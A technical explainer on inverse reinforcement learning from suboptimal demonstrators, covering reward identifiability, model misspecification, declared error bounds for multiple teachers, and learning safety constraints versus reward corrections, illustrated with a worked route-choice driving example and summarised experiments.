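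A learner that exactly matches the teacher's feature totals earns the same return as the teacher, including any losses from the teacher's mistakes. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that a learner with a reward function can run ordinary reinforcement learning and may end up with a better policy than the expert's. For example, the noisy driver at λ = 0.2 takes the back road on 69.5% of trips and earns 0.796 on average, as does an imitator. A learner that assumes the right noise model recovers the ranking of the three roads, takes the back road every time and earns 0.855.

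Suppose another driver misses the turning for the back road on three trips in five and ends up in the fast lane. He earns 0.4 × 0.855 = 0.342, and an imitator again earns the same. A learner that treats his errors as random infers that he prefers the fast lane, because he uses it more often. It then takes the fast lane on every trip and earns nothing. Planning removes the errors that the learner recognises, but it makes errors more frequent when the learner mistakes them for preferences.

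### Goals and irrationality fit the same behaviour

Ideally the learner would work out the teacher's goals and errors together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, meaning any function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and bias. A learner that knows the policy p(R) perfectly still has to separate it into p and R.

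Any reward fits any policy, because some planner maps the one to the other. Four of the possible pairs for a driver who always takes the back road are:

| How the driver plans | What the driver wants | What a car with that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Competently | Fuel economy | Take the back road |
| Takes the back road whatever the reward | Nothing | Anything |
| Maximises the reward of the next action only | To do what he in fact does | Take the back road |
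| Picks whatever is worst for him | To waste fuel | Take the fast lane |

Watching the driver in other cities does not help, because a perverse driver who wants to waste fuel behaves everywhere like a competent driver who wants to save it. The rank test of Rolland and colleagues works because they assume a noisily optimal teacher. With no assumption about the planner, every policy the learner could choose has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward. The motorway car that picks one of its two lanes at random, with equal probability, exactly meets this bound, with a worst-case regret of 1 out of a possible 2.

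A natural remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given a program for any pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward yields the policy. A few more lines turn that policy into the second or third pair in the table, and two minus signs turn the first pair into the fourth. In any programming language where those operations are short, the second and third pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits, and the fourth is almost exactly as simple as the first.

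The other step in the argument is that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strong the effect is for each product. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may change their mind when asked again.

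The first step is a proof, but Armstrong and Mindermann present the second as a conjecture, and there is a serious objection to it. The reasonable pair may be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, since human behaviour is complex too. If behaviour really does come from goals and biases, a program that generates it from them may be hard to shorten. Their reasoning would also count against using simplicity in physics, where one degenerate way to divide the world into laws and initial conditions is to have the laws list every event that happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. The analogy is imperfect, though, because physical laws seem to hold whatever the initial conditions are, and nobody has found a separate reward function in the brain.

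The reply also does not rule out the fourth pair. If the reasonable pair is the simplest, its negative is only a few characters longer. One bit of information is enough to rule out the negative, but that bit is an assumption that the driver is on the whole trying to get what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because we cannot get them from observation. They infer that people share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's aims and lapses.

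### How far a wrong model distorts the reward

Every method for learning from imperfect teachers assumes some model of how the teacher's behavior relates to the reward, and no such model will be exactly right about people. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors are harmless. They suppose that the teacher follows one model while the learner, with unlimited data, assumes another. They then ask whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

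| The learner assumes that the teacher | Teachers for whom the optimal policies come out right | Teachers for whom the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Is optimal | Only those who take every optimal action and no other | None |
| Is Boltzmann-rational | Any who take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Boltzmann-rational teachers with any noise level |
| Maximises causal entropy | No simple description | Causal-entropy teachers with any noise level |

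A Boltzmann-rational teacher chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)/λ), where Q\* is the ordinary optimal action value. The maximum causal entropy policy uses softened values instead.

The middle row is encouraging for an unrestricted learner. Suppose a driver takes the back road on half of his trips, the fast lane out of habit on 40% and the slow lane on 10%. A Boltzmann learner correctly concludes that the back road is best and earns 0.855, compared with the driver's 0.496. But it also ranks the fast lane above the slow lane, so a car that has to stay on the motorway would choose the fast lane and earn nothing. A restricted learner needs the right ranking, and the only modelling error that preserves it is a wrong noise level. Even that error changes the scale of the reward, which misleads a learner that subtracts its own penalties.

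None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct values would still give a similar ranking. Their later work shows that this need not be so. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two rewards are by

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat R_1 - \hat R_2\|_2$$

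The standardised reward R̂ is what remains of R after removing everything that potential shaping or moving reward between an action's outcomes could add, scaled to length 1. The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. When the distance is 0.5, the angle between the standardised rewards is 60°.

With this measure, they prove that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible if either the assumed discount factor or the assumed transition probabilities differ at all from the teacher's. For the discount factor, this happens for the same reason that a learner switched lanes when γ rose from 0.9 to 0.91. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a designer will rarely know the right value.

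Small errors in the observed policy can be worse still. Skalse and Abate show that, for any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, two rewards can be almost as far apart as possible while their policies are arbitrarily close. If one road is worth 0.01 more than another and λ = 1, a driver takes it on 50.25% of trips, and reversing the preference changes that to 49.75%. Confusing these two preferences does little harm, because the driver barely cares which road he takes. Errors about rare actions are more dangerous. The careful driver at λ = 0.02 uses the slow lane once in 5,000 trips and almost never uses the fast lane. If he strays into the fast lane by accident once in 1,000 trips, a learner that assumes the noise model is correct ranks the fast lane above the slow lane, and the motorway car takes the wrong lane.

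These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and a single bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. Prior knowledge can exclude such pairs. For instance, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal. But the designer must then be sure that the true reward has that form. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other data.

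### Known signs, rankings and expertise

A modest assumption is that the designer knows which features are good and which are bad, but not how much each one matters. Syed and Schapire used it in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). After reversing the bad features, the designer can take every weight to be nonnegative and scale the weights to sum to 1. The learner then solves

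$$\max_\pi\ \min_{w \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1}\ w \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \hat\mu\big)$$

where μ̂ again stands for the demonstrations' feature totals. The inner minimum puts all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead over the teacher is smallest, so the learner makes its smallest lead as large as it can. The result is never negative if the learner can copy the teacher. If it is positive, the learner beats the teacher whatever the true weights are.

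The driver who keeps missing his turning has feature totals of (0.684, 0) for the back road and the slow lane. If both features are good, the learner's best policy in the game is to take the back road on 70% of trips and the slow lane on 30%, which puts it 0.513 ahead of the driver on each feature. Under the true weights this policy earns 0.804, compared with 0.342 for the driver and zero for the noise model. The game's weights are the ones least favourable to the learner, not an estimate of the driver's reward. The game also depends entirely on the assumed signs of the weights. If each step in the slow lane actually had a reward of −0.9, the same policy would earn 0.137, less than the driver.

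Rankings give the learner information about how quality varies. In T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, someone ranks imperfect trajectories, and the learner fits a reward to the rankings. It models the probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i as

$$\frac{e^{r(\tau_j)}}{e^{r(\tau_i)} + e^{r(\tau_j)}}$$

where r(τ) is the total reward along a trajectory. Suppose the demonstrations include only the two motorway lanes, and someone ranks the slow lane higher. With the fuel-economy feature, which is highest on the back road, the learner gives economy a positive weight and takes the back road, which no demonstration showed. With separate markers for each road, the ranking would reveal nothing about the back road.

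Its successor, D-REX (2020), produces the rankings automatically. It copies the teacher's policy, adds increasing amounts of noise and assumes that noisier versions are worse. That assumption is false for the driver who misses his turning, because choosing among the three roads at random earns 0.513, more than he does. The automatic ranking would therefore be reversed.

Kim and colleagues note that the theory behind these methods gives conditions for improving on the demonstrations but not for recovering the right set of rewards. Rankings also do not help when teachers are equally good at different things. In one of their counterexamples, action 1 is the best of three. The data contain one demonstration of action 1, two that almost always take action 2, and one of action 3. The rankings place each of the first three demonstrations above the last. The fitted reward goes entirely to action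 2 because two of the three comparisons favour it. But the example omits the most useful comparison, which would rank the demonstration of action 1 above one of those for action 2 and put action 1 ahead.

Another option is to assume that all teachers share one reward but differ in how noisy they are. Methods such as Beliaev and Pedarsani's (2025) estimate each teacher's expertise and give more weight to the reliable ones. Kim and colleagues show that bad teachers can still outweigh a good one under this kind of likelihood. Suppose one teacher takes the better of two actions nine times out of ten, and several others always take the worse one. Even if the learner knows in advance that the first teacher's noise level is a fifth of the others', five bad teachers will make it prefer the worse action. Estimating the noise levels from the same data can make this problem worse, because the learner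 can mistake consistency for expertise. If both make the same number of choices, a single teacher who always takes the worse action then outweighs the one who is right nine times out of ten.

### Adding a teacher with a known shortfall

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, avoid a noise model. They assume one optimal teacher and several others, each with a known limit ξ on how much return it loses from any starting state. A racing team with professional drivers, test drivers and trainees might have such data. The optimal teacher determines the feasible reward set as before, with an unknown gap A(s, a) for each action that teacher avoids. Each additional teacher, with policy π_i and limit ξ_i, then adds the constraint

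$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \xi_i$$

from every starting state. In words, the gaps that the weaker teacher runs into cannot add up to more than its stated loss.

The motorway car lacked this kind of evidence. Suppose one driver always takes the back road, which is optimal, and a second always takes the slow lane and loses at most 0.2 per trip. The slow lane's gap is then at most 0.2. The fast lane's gap is still unknown, but neither lane can beat the back road. The car therefore loses at most 0.2 by taking the slow lane instead of the better of the two lanes. The designer can recommend the slow lane with that guarantee, even though the exact ranking is still unknown.

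The second teacher helps only if it behaves differently from the first and performs fairly well. If ξ is as large as the greatest possible loss, the constraint rules nothing out. Poiani and colleagues also prove that estimating the smaller set takes more data than estimating the set from a single teacher. Sampling every state and action equally often is the best possible strategy, up to constant factors, when the weaker teachers are close enough to optimal.

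### Declared error bounds without an optimal teacher

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal teacher as well. The designer declares, for each teacher k, an upper bound ε_k on how far that teacher falls short of the best possible return. They scale occupancy measures to add up to 1 and restrict rewards to nonnegative entries that also add up to 1, so that the bounds have a fixed meaning. Writing d_k for teacher k's occupancy measure, a reward r is feasible for that teacher if

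$$\max_{d}\ r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k$$

where d ranges over every occupancy measure that some policy can produce. The joint feasible set contains the rewards that pass this test for every teacher. It is easy to compute, because r belongs to it exactly when some function v of the state satisfies

$$v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \ge r(s,a), \qquad (1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\,v(s) - r\cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k$$

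for every state, action and teacher, where μ₀ is the starting distribution. The first condition makes v at least as large as the optimal value of each state. The average in the second is therefore at least the best return, and the condition keeps each teacher within its bound of that average. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so a standard linear program can search the set.

Two drivers illustrate the effect of intersecting the sets. The first, who ends up in the fast lane on three trips in five, loses 0.513 per trip. The second misses the turning on one trip in five and loses 0.171. If the designer declares exactly these losses, in the units of the route problem, and we ignore the slow lane, the first driver's bound alone allows the fast lane to be worth up to 1.28 more than the back road. The second driver's bound reduces that to 0.21. Adding a hundred drivers like the first would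 not loosen this limit, whereas in a likelihood they could outweigh the second driver.

Adding another teacher can only shrink the set of feasible rewards or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new teacher's declared bound is less than α/|Z|, where Z is the set of state-action pairs that earlier teachers visited and α is the share of the new teacher's time spent outside Z. This is because all the earlier teachers are optimal under a reward spread evenly over Z and zero elsewhere, while the new teacher loses α/|Z|. A bound smaller than this loss makes that reward infeasible.

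### Two ways to recover the right rewards

How close does the joint set come to the rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal? Kim and colleagues write d\* for that policy's occupancy measure and define the gap as the most it can lose under any reward still in the set. Their first recovery theorem uses teachers whose behaviour, perhaps after averaging, is close to optimal:

$$\text{Gap} \le \min_{(d,\epsilon)}\big\{\|d-d^*\|_1 + \epsilon\big\}$$

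The minimum runs over all weighted averages of the teachers' pairs (d_k, ε_k). The first step of the proof is that an average of teachers loses at most the average of their bounds. Moving from the average teacher to d\* then changes the return by at most the distance between them, since no reward entry exceeds 1. Several teachers with different faults can therefore give a good bound together if their mixture resembles the optimal policy.

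The second theorem needs no teacher, or mixture of teachers, near the optimum. Take any bad reward r̃, one under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. The theorem requires a correct reward r′ and a teacher k such that r̃ favours the optimal policy over that teacher by more than r′ does, and such that the teacher's loss under r′ is within δ of its declared bound. The teacher's loss under the bad reward is then

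$$\underbrace{\text{loss of } d^* \text{ under } \tilde r}_{>\,\delta} \;+\; \underbrace{(\tilde r - r')\cdot(d^*-d_k)}_{>\,0} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{loss of } d_k \text{ under } r'}_{\ge\,\epsilon_k-\delta} \;>\; \epsilon_k$$

which violates that teacher's constraint, so r̃ is not in the set. If every bad reward meets such a teacher, the gap is at most δ. Kim and colleagues describe this as a coverage condition and show that a finite number of teachers can satisfy a slightly stronger version of it. But it also requires accurate bounds. A designer who declares generous ones for safety leaves slack in the last term, and the argument fails.

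Declared bounds also limit how small the gap can get. Suppose some policy can spend much of its time on an action that neither the teachers nor the optimal policy ever takes. Under a reward that is constant except for a small bonus on that action, every teacher can fall short of the best possible return by exactly the smallest declared bound. That reward is still feasible, and the optimal policy falls short by the same amount. Adding teachers who avoid the action won't change this unless one of them has a smaller bound.

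The choice of a single reward therefore still matters. The method picks the reward that maximizes the gap in return between the average teacher and a poor baseline policy, which rules out a constant reward whenever another feasible reward separates the two. A designer who knows that one teacher outperforms another by at least some margin can add this as another linear constraint.

### Results with 1 to 20 teachers

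Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. A teacher that doesn't know about a portal acts as if it were not there. In the first test, teacher k knows the first k portals, so quality and coverage rise with each new teacher. In the second, teacher k knows only portal k, so coverage rises but quality does not. Each teacher supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and every declared bound was 0.1. The table gives averages over 20 random maps.

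| Test | Method | Loss with 1 teacher | Loss with 20 teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and coverage rise | Declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Quality and coverage rise | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Only coverage rises | Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Only coverage rises | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are better evidence, because in the first test the twentieth teacher knows every portal and is optimal. When twenty teachers each knew only one portal, the optimal route was nearly the best under the learned reward, while maximum entropy IRL hardly improved.

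"Loss" here means how much the truly optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, not how much true reward a learner would lose by planning with it. A constant reward would score a perfect 0, so the figures are informative only because the selection rule looks for a reward that separates the teachers from the baseline. That rule probably also accounts for part of the success. Results such as 0.002 and 0.043 describe only the selected reward. With every bound at 0.1, the feasible set still contains rewards under which the optimal policy loses 0.1, such as one that rewards the agent for standing still and using the portal action where there is no portal.

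### A test with a language model

The same idea extends to problems too large to represent in a table. Kim and colleagues train neural networks for the reward and the value function, and replace the constraints with penalties evaluated on the recorded data. The constraints then hold only approximately, and only where there are data.

Kim and colleagues tried a variant of this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight language model, with arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial teachers knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. After training, the model scored the correct answer to each of 200 new questions and a version of that answer with one wrong tool name. It scored the correct answer higher 63.7% of the time with one teacher and 75.2% with all five, and averaged 70.2% across one to five teachers. Maximum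 entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% they give for a constant reward. They attribute this to the method fitting pooled data from teachers who were mostly wrong.

The comparison gives the new method an advantage because its baseline was the correct answer with every tool name replaced by "unknown", the same mistake that all the teachers make. Subtracting the baseline's score removes much of what the mistake adds to an answer's score by being common. To build such a baseline, a designer must already know both the correct answers and the teachers' shared error. Kim and colleagues also did not train a model to maximise the learned score. The test therefore shows that the score can be used to identify answers that are better than any the teachers gave, but not that a model trained on it would write such answers or outperform one fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations.

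### Where the bounds come from

The designer has to supply the error bounds, which Kim and colleagues name as a limitation. If the designer declares a loss of 0.1 for the second driver instead of 0.171, the back road can be worth at most 0.5 more than the fast lane, which excludes the true difference of 0.855. Bounds that are too loose admit badly wrong rewards. When the right values are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild bounds and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. Monitoring performance requires some measure other than the learned reward, and a designer who has a good one may not need IRL.

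An optional margin m discourages the learner from doing things that no teacher did. Normally, v(s) minus the discounted average of v over the next states must be at least r(s, a). The margin raises this minimum to r(s, a) + m for every state-action pair that no teacher visited. Because v may be above the true optimal values, an optimal policy for such a reward can still use those pairs, but for at most a fraction ε/m of its discounted time, where ε is the smallest declared bound. This is a fairly weak limit, since ε = 0.1 and m = 0.2 would still allow half of that time.

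It offers no protection when the risky action is one the teachers often take. Suppose the second driver uses the motorway on one trip in five because the back road is icy, not because of a missed turning, and the car's state does not record ice. The designer counts those trips as mistakes and declares a loss of 0.171. To do better than the driver, the learner then takes the back road every day, even when it is icy.

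## Keeping safety limits in the reward or in a separate constraint

Suppose the car's state does record ice. The driver takes the back road on dry days and the motorway on icy ones, although the back road would save fuel on both. A learner can represent this caution in two ways. It can subtract a large enough penalty for ice from the reward to make the motorway the better choice on icy days. Or it can leave the fuel reward as it is and set a separate limit on exposure to ice, as in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

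Either version can reproduce the driver's trips. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, favour separate constraints, because a simple reward with a set of hard constraints is often a shorter description of behaviour than a reward that has to explain everything alone. Their method takes the reward as known and repeatedly adds the constraint that best explains the demonstrations. Later work on inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) generally also assumes a known reward, because different combinations of reward and constraints can explain the same demonstrations (*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

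As in the route problem, a constraint here is hard if its budget is zero and soft if its budget is above zero.

### Budgets that a reward cannot enforce

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that plain IRL can produce an unsafe learner even when the learner knows the teacher's policy exactly. A simplified version of their example has one state and two actions. Action A has a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1, action B has zero for both, and the safety limit allows A at most half the time. The teacher therefore does best by choosing each action half the time.

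Without a constraint, a single reward function can make this policy optimal only if A and B earn the same reward. If one earned more, always choosing it would beat the mixture. But if they earn the same, every policy is optimal, including always choosing A, which uses twice the budget.

An unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, while in some CMDPs every optimal policy is random. In Lindner and colleagues' example, each action has its own cost and a budget of one half. The only safe policy is to choose the actions with equal probability, so any deterministic policy a planner returns is unsafe.

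The car that is allowed to take the back road on one trip in five has the same problem. A penalty of 0.1 per step lowers the back road's reward from 0.5 to 0.4, the same as the slow lane's, so every mixture of the two is optimal. If the penalty is slightly smaller, the car always takes the back road and uses five times its budget, and if it is slightly larger, the car never takes it and forgoes the extra return that the budget allows.

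In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues likewise describe a constrained problem whose optimal policy no weighted sum of the rewards can induce. They solve it by adding the penalty weights to the agent's state and updating them while it acts. In the two-action example, the penalty on A would rise while the agent is over budget and fall while it is under, so the agent would keep switching between the two actions. The agent still needs the cost and the budget as separate quantities to make those updates.

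An entropy term in the teacher's objective also removes the tie. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that if the agent maximises reward plus entropy, a constrained problem has the same single solution as an unconstrained one with a suitable penalty. A reward that values A and B equally then produces only the even mixture. The tie returns if the agent drops the entropy term after training.

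Lindner and colleagues' second result concerns several tasks that share a limit. If A earns 2 in a second task and everything else stays the same, the teacher again chooses each action half the time, because the budget allows no more of A. For that to be optimal, the penalty on A must be exactly 1 in the first task and exactly 2 in the second, so no shared penalty explains both. A learner that carries the penalty of 1 into the second task always chooses A. Entropy doesn't solve this problem, because at a noise level of 1 the learner would still choose A 73% of the time. In Lindner and colleagues' experiments, even a version of IRL that was given every task's reward and learned a shared penalty produced unsafe policies.

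Penalties work better for hard limits. If the rules banned A altogether, any penalty above 2 would keep the learner away from it in both tasks. However, the demonstrations do not show how large the penalty has to be. Those from the first task fit penalties of 1.01 and 100 equally well.

### Learning a cost or a correction

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches for a learner that knows the reward r and sees one teacher in one environment. Write J(π, f) for the return of policy π under reward f. ICRL solves

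$$\max_c\ \max_{\lambda}\ \min_\pi\ J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c)$$

The innermost step finds the policy that does best under the reward minus the current penalty. The middle step adjusts the multiplier λ, which rises while that policy breaks the constraint. The outer step looks for the cost function c that makes the teacher perform best relative to that policy. The learner keeps c and uses it as a constraint.

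Reward correction merges the multiplier and the cost into one term, Δr, and solves

$$\max_{\Delta r}\ \min_\pi\ J(\pi_E,\, r+\Delta r) - J(\pi,\, r+\Delta r)$$

This leaves two nested steps instead of three. The learner keeps the corrected reward r + Δr and plans with it as usual, without checking a budget.

A correction is feasible if no action is better than the teacher's under r + Δr, which is the usual condition for a feasible reward. The conditions for a feasible cost depend on how the actions the teacher avoids compare with the teacher's own under the known reward. If an avoided action would have earned more, its expected cost must be higher than that of the teacher's action, or else the teacher would have taken it. If it would have earned no more, its expected cost must not be higher, because the reward already explains why the teacher avoided it.

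This sorting takes data. Yue and colleagues assume that the learner can query every state-action pair equally often, and they bound the number of samples it needs to estimate each feasible set to within ε. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds are

$$n_{\text{correction}} \le \frac{4\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, SA}{(1-\gamma)^4 \epsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{ICRL}} \le \frac{\gamma^2 \sigma^2\, SA}{(1-\gamma)^6 \epsilon^2}$$

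where σ grows with the largest possible cost and with how close the avoided actions come to earning the same as the teacher's. Apart from σ, ICRL's bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The extra samples go into estimating how much reward each avoided action would have earned in the long run. Both formulas are upper limits for one way of sampling, so the true difference could be smaller.

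### The same limit in a new environment

The extra data pay off when the environment changes. In Yue and colleagues' main example, one path earns 2 but passes through a dangerous state, and a safe path earns 1. The teacher takes the safe path. Reward correction explains this with a penalty of 1 + β on the dangerous state, for some β above zero. The learner then moves to a target environment where the dangerous path earns 2 + β and the safe one 1 − β. With β = 0.5, the values are:

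| Environment | What the learner uses | Dangerous path | Safe path | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Reward alone | 2 | 1 | Dangerous |
| Source | Reward with a penalty of 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Safe |
| Target | Reward with the same penalty | 1 | 0.5 | Dangerous |
| Target | Reward with the state forbidden | Not allowed | 0.5 | Safe |

The penalty must exceed 1 in the source and 2 in the target. A penalty of 3 would have worked in both environments and fits the teacher's behaviour equally well. The correction always fails in this example because β sets both the size of the penalty and the size of the change, leaving the penalty short by exactly β. Still, a learner with demonstrations only from the source cannot know how much larger the penalty should be, whereas a ban does not require choosing a size.

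Yue and colleagues also give a general condition for failure. In the source, the correction makes the dangerous action worse than the teacher's by some margin. If the new rewards and dynamics raise the dangerous action's relative value by more than that margin, the learner takes it. They check this in a small grid with γ = 0.7, where a penalty of 3 on one cell makes the unsafe move worth 1.9 and the safe one 2.401. Doubling the goal's reward and making some moves random raises the unsafe move's value to 6.8 and the safe one's to 4.046, so the learner enters the forbidden cell.

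They then tested both methods in four 7 × 7 grid worlds with forbidden cells. In the source environments, the goal was worth 1 and the agent moved at random 5% of the time. In the target environments, the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15, and the agent moved at random 10% of the time. Reward correction learned faster in all four sources, but the corrected rewards led to violations in the targets. With the learned costs, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the teacher's.

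These results are weak evidence of how often corrections fail after ordinary changes, because multiplying the goal's reward by as much as 15 while the penalty stays fixed is a severe test. A milder test used a simulated two-legged robot that had to stay out of a region behind its starting point. Rewards rose by only 10% in the target, and the robot's observations became slightly noisy. The correction again failed to prevent violations, and the learned cost transferred better. This comparison used three random seeds.

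### Where the guarantee stops

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that the learned cost keeps the learner away from some of the dangerous state-action pairs in the target, namely those that would earn more than the teacher in the source and more than the best safe policy in the target. The teacher must have had a reason other than reward to avoid these pairs in the source, so every feasible cost function gives them a positive cost. With a budget of zero, the learner is then not allowed to choose them, whatever the new rewards and dynamics are. The proof assumes that the learner has estimated the cost accurately enough.

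The guarantee does not cover dangers that the teacher had no incentive to approach. Suppose the driver always takes the back road, and the slow lane contains a hazard he would never risk. The known reward is 0.5 for the back road and 0.4 for the slow lane, so the rewards already explain his choice and ICRL assigns the slow lane no cost. If the back road then closes, the slow lane offers the highest reward and the learner drives into the hazard. A reward correction fails in the same way, because the driver's trips require no correction.

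A learned cost can also be too strict. Blocking every action the teacher never took would be safe, but the learner might miss much better policies. Yue and colleagues bound this loss using the principal angles between the source and target dynamics, much as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour did for rewards. The bound requires the true costs to be the same in both environments and every policy to visit every safe state with some minimum frequency, which few real environments would satisfy.

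Soft constraints weaken the safety guarantee because it then depends on the exact size of the learned cost. Suppose entering a certain cell truly costs 1 and the budget is 0.8, so the teacher avoids the direct route through it. A learned cost of 0.85 is consistent with this choice, since it also exceeds 0.8. In the target environment, a move towards the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The direct route's expected cost under the learned function is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is within the budget, so the learner takes it, even though the true expected cost is 0.9 and exceeds the budget.

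Even so, the learned cost has an advantage over the correction, because changing the reward does not change a policy's cost. Yue and colleagues raised the goal's reward in one grid from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2, with a small positive budget. The correction kept the policy safe up to 1.4 but failed from 1.6 onwards, while the learned cost kept it safe throughout. Their theory for soft constraints assumes a deterministic teacher, so it does not cover teachers who randomize between actions to use up a budget, as in Lindner and colleagues' example.

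### Better results from the simpler method

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that the two optimisation problems have the same value whenever the class of possible cost functions is closed under positive scaling, meaning that if it contains c, it also contains λc for every λ ≥ 0. The learner can then absorb the multiplier into the cost, so the middle step is unnecessary. Earlier methods needed the multiplier because they represented costs as the output of a classifier, which can't exceed 1.

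They tested reward correction on five simulated robots from the 2022 benchmark, most of which had to stay out of part of their track. They measured the share of episodes with at least one violation and the feasible reward, which is the return collected before the first violation. They compared the methods on four summary statistics, including the mean and median across tasks.

A basic version of reward correction had fewer violations than the standard inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) method, and the difference was statistically significant on three of the four statistics. An improved version also collected more feasible reward, with a significant difference on all four. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations for one robot were replaced with unsafe ones, both methods kept violations near zero, and reward correction's lead in feasible reward was significant only at 20%.

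The comparison also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm for each method. Hugessen and colleagues tried running ICRL with the algorithm they used for their own method, but none of six settings worked well across the five tasks. They conclude that reward correction can compete with ICRL, but they don't claim it is always better, and they report large variation within each task.

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* applies the method to small robot cars in Duckietown, a test environment for autonomous driving. The known reward was for speed, and the demonstrations came from a controller that kept to the right-hand lane. On a large loop, the learned correction nearly doubled the time in the correct lane compared with the speed reward alone. The car still left the lane more often than one trained on a hand-designed reward, though the latter hardly moved. A correction of this kind is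 not enough to enforce a limit that the car must never break.

The two sets of results are compatible. Hugessen and colleagues train and test in the same environment, so a penalty only needs to be large enough for that environment, and Yue and colleagues also find that reward correction learns faster in that setting. They disagree about how to use the learned term afterwards. Yue and colleagues add it unchanged to the reward in the target environment. Hugessen and colleagues say a learner can instead treat it as a cost in a new constrained problem, with a newly tuned multiplier, and they see no loss in transferability.

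In the example with two paths, the learned penalty of 1.5 would become a cost of 1.5 on the dangerous state. With a budget of zero, the learner would avoid that state in the target too. This works only if the learned term is zero in every state that safe behaviour visits. Potential shaping can spread a correction over harmless states, and a zero budget would then forbid those as well. Hugessen and colleagues reduce this risk by discouraging negative costs and pushing the cost towards zero on the teacher's trajectories.

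A soft limit also needs a new threshold, because the learned cost has an arbitrary scale. Suppose the teacher takes the back road on one trip in five to stay within a budget, and the learner finds a penalty of 0.1 a step. The teacher's expected total under this cost is 0.2 × 1.71 × 0.1, or about 0.034, which can serve as the threshold. If fuel savings then become twice as valuable, a car with a fixed penalty of 0.1 would take the back road every time, because that road would be worth 0.9 a step after the penalty and the other route 0.8. With the threshold, the car would still take the back road on only one trip in five. This assumes that the teacher used the whole budget, and neither group tested learning by reward correction together with acting under a separate constraint.

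### Known limits and an unknown reward

Sometimes the designer knows the safety limits but has to learn the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study this case for noisy teachers. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads, and a rule allows him to take the second on at most 75% of trips. The true reward is 0 for the first road and 2 for the second, and the noise level is 1. Without the rule, he would take the second road on 88% of trips, so with the rule he takes it on 75%.

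A learner that ignores the rule infers that the second road is worth log 3, or about 1.10, more than the first, when the true difference is 2. If the rule is later removed, this learner keeps taking the second road on 75% of trips, as though the rule still applied. A learner that knows the rule can only conclude that the difference is at least 1.10, because any larger difference would also bring the driver to the limit.

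In general, a limit that the teacher only just satisfies adds a multiple of its cost function to the rewards that fit a noisy teacher. With several limits, Cao and colleagues' formula gains the term

$$\sum_i \xi_i\, c_i(s,a)$$

Each multiplier ξ_i can be any nonnegative number if the teacher is exactly at limit i, and is zero if the teacher is below it. Potential shaping is therefore no longer the only freedom in the reward, and the learner can't tell how much the teacher would have gained by breaking the limit.

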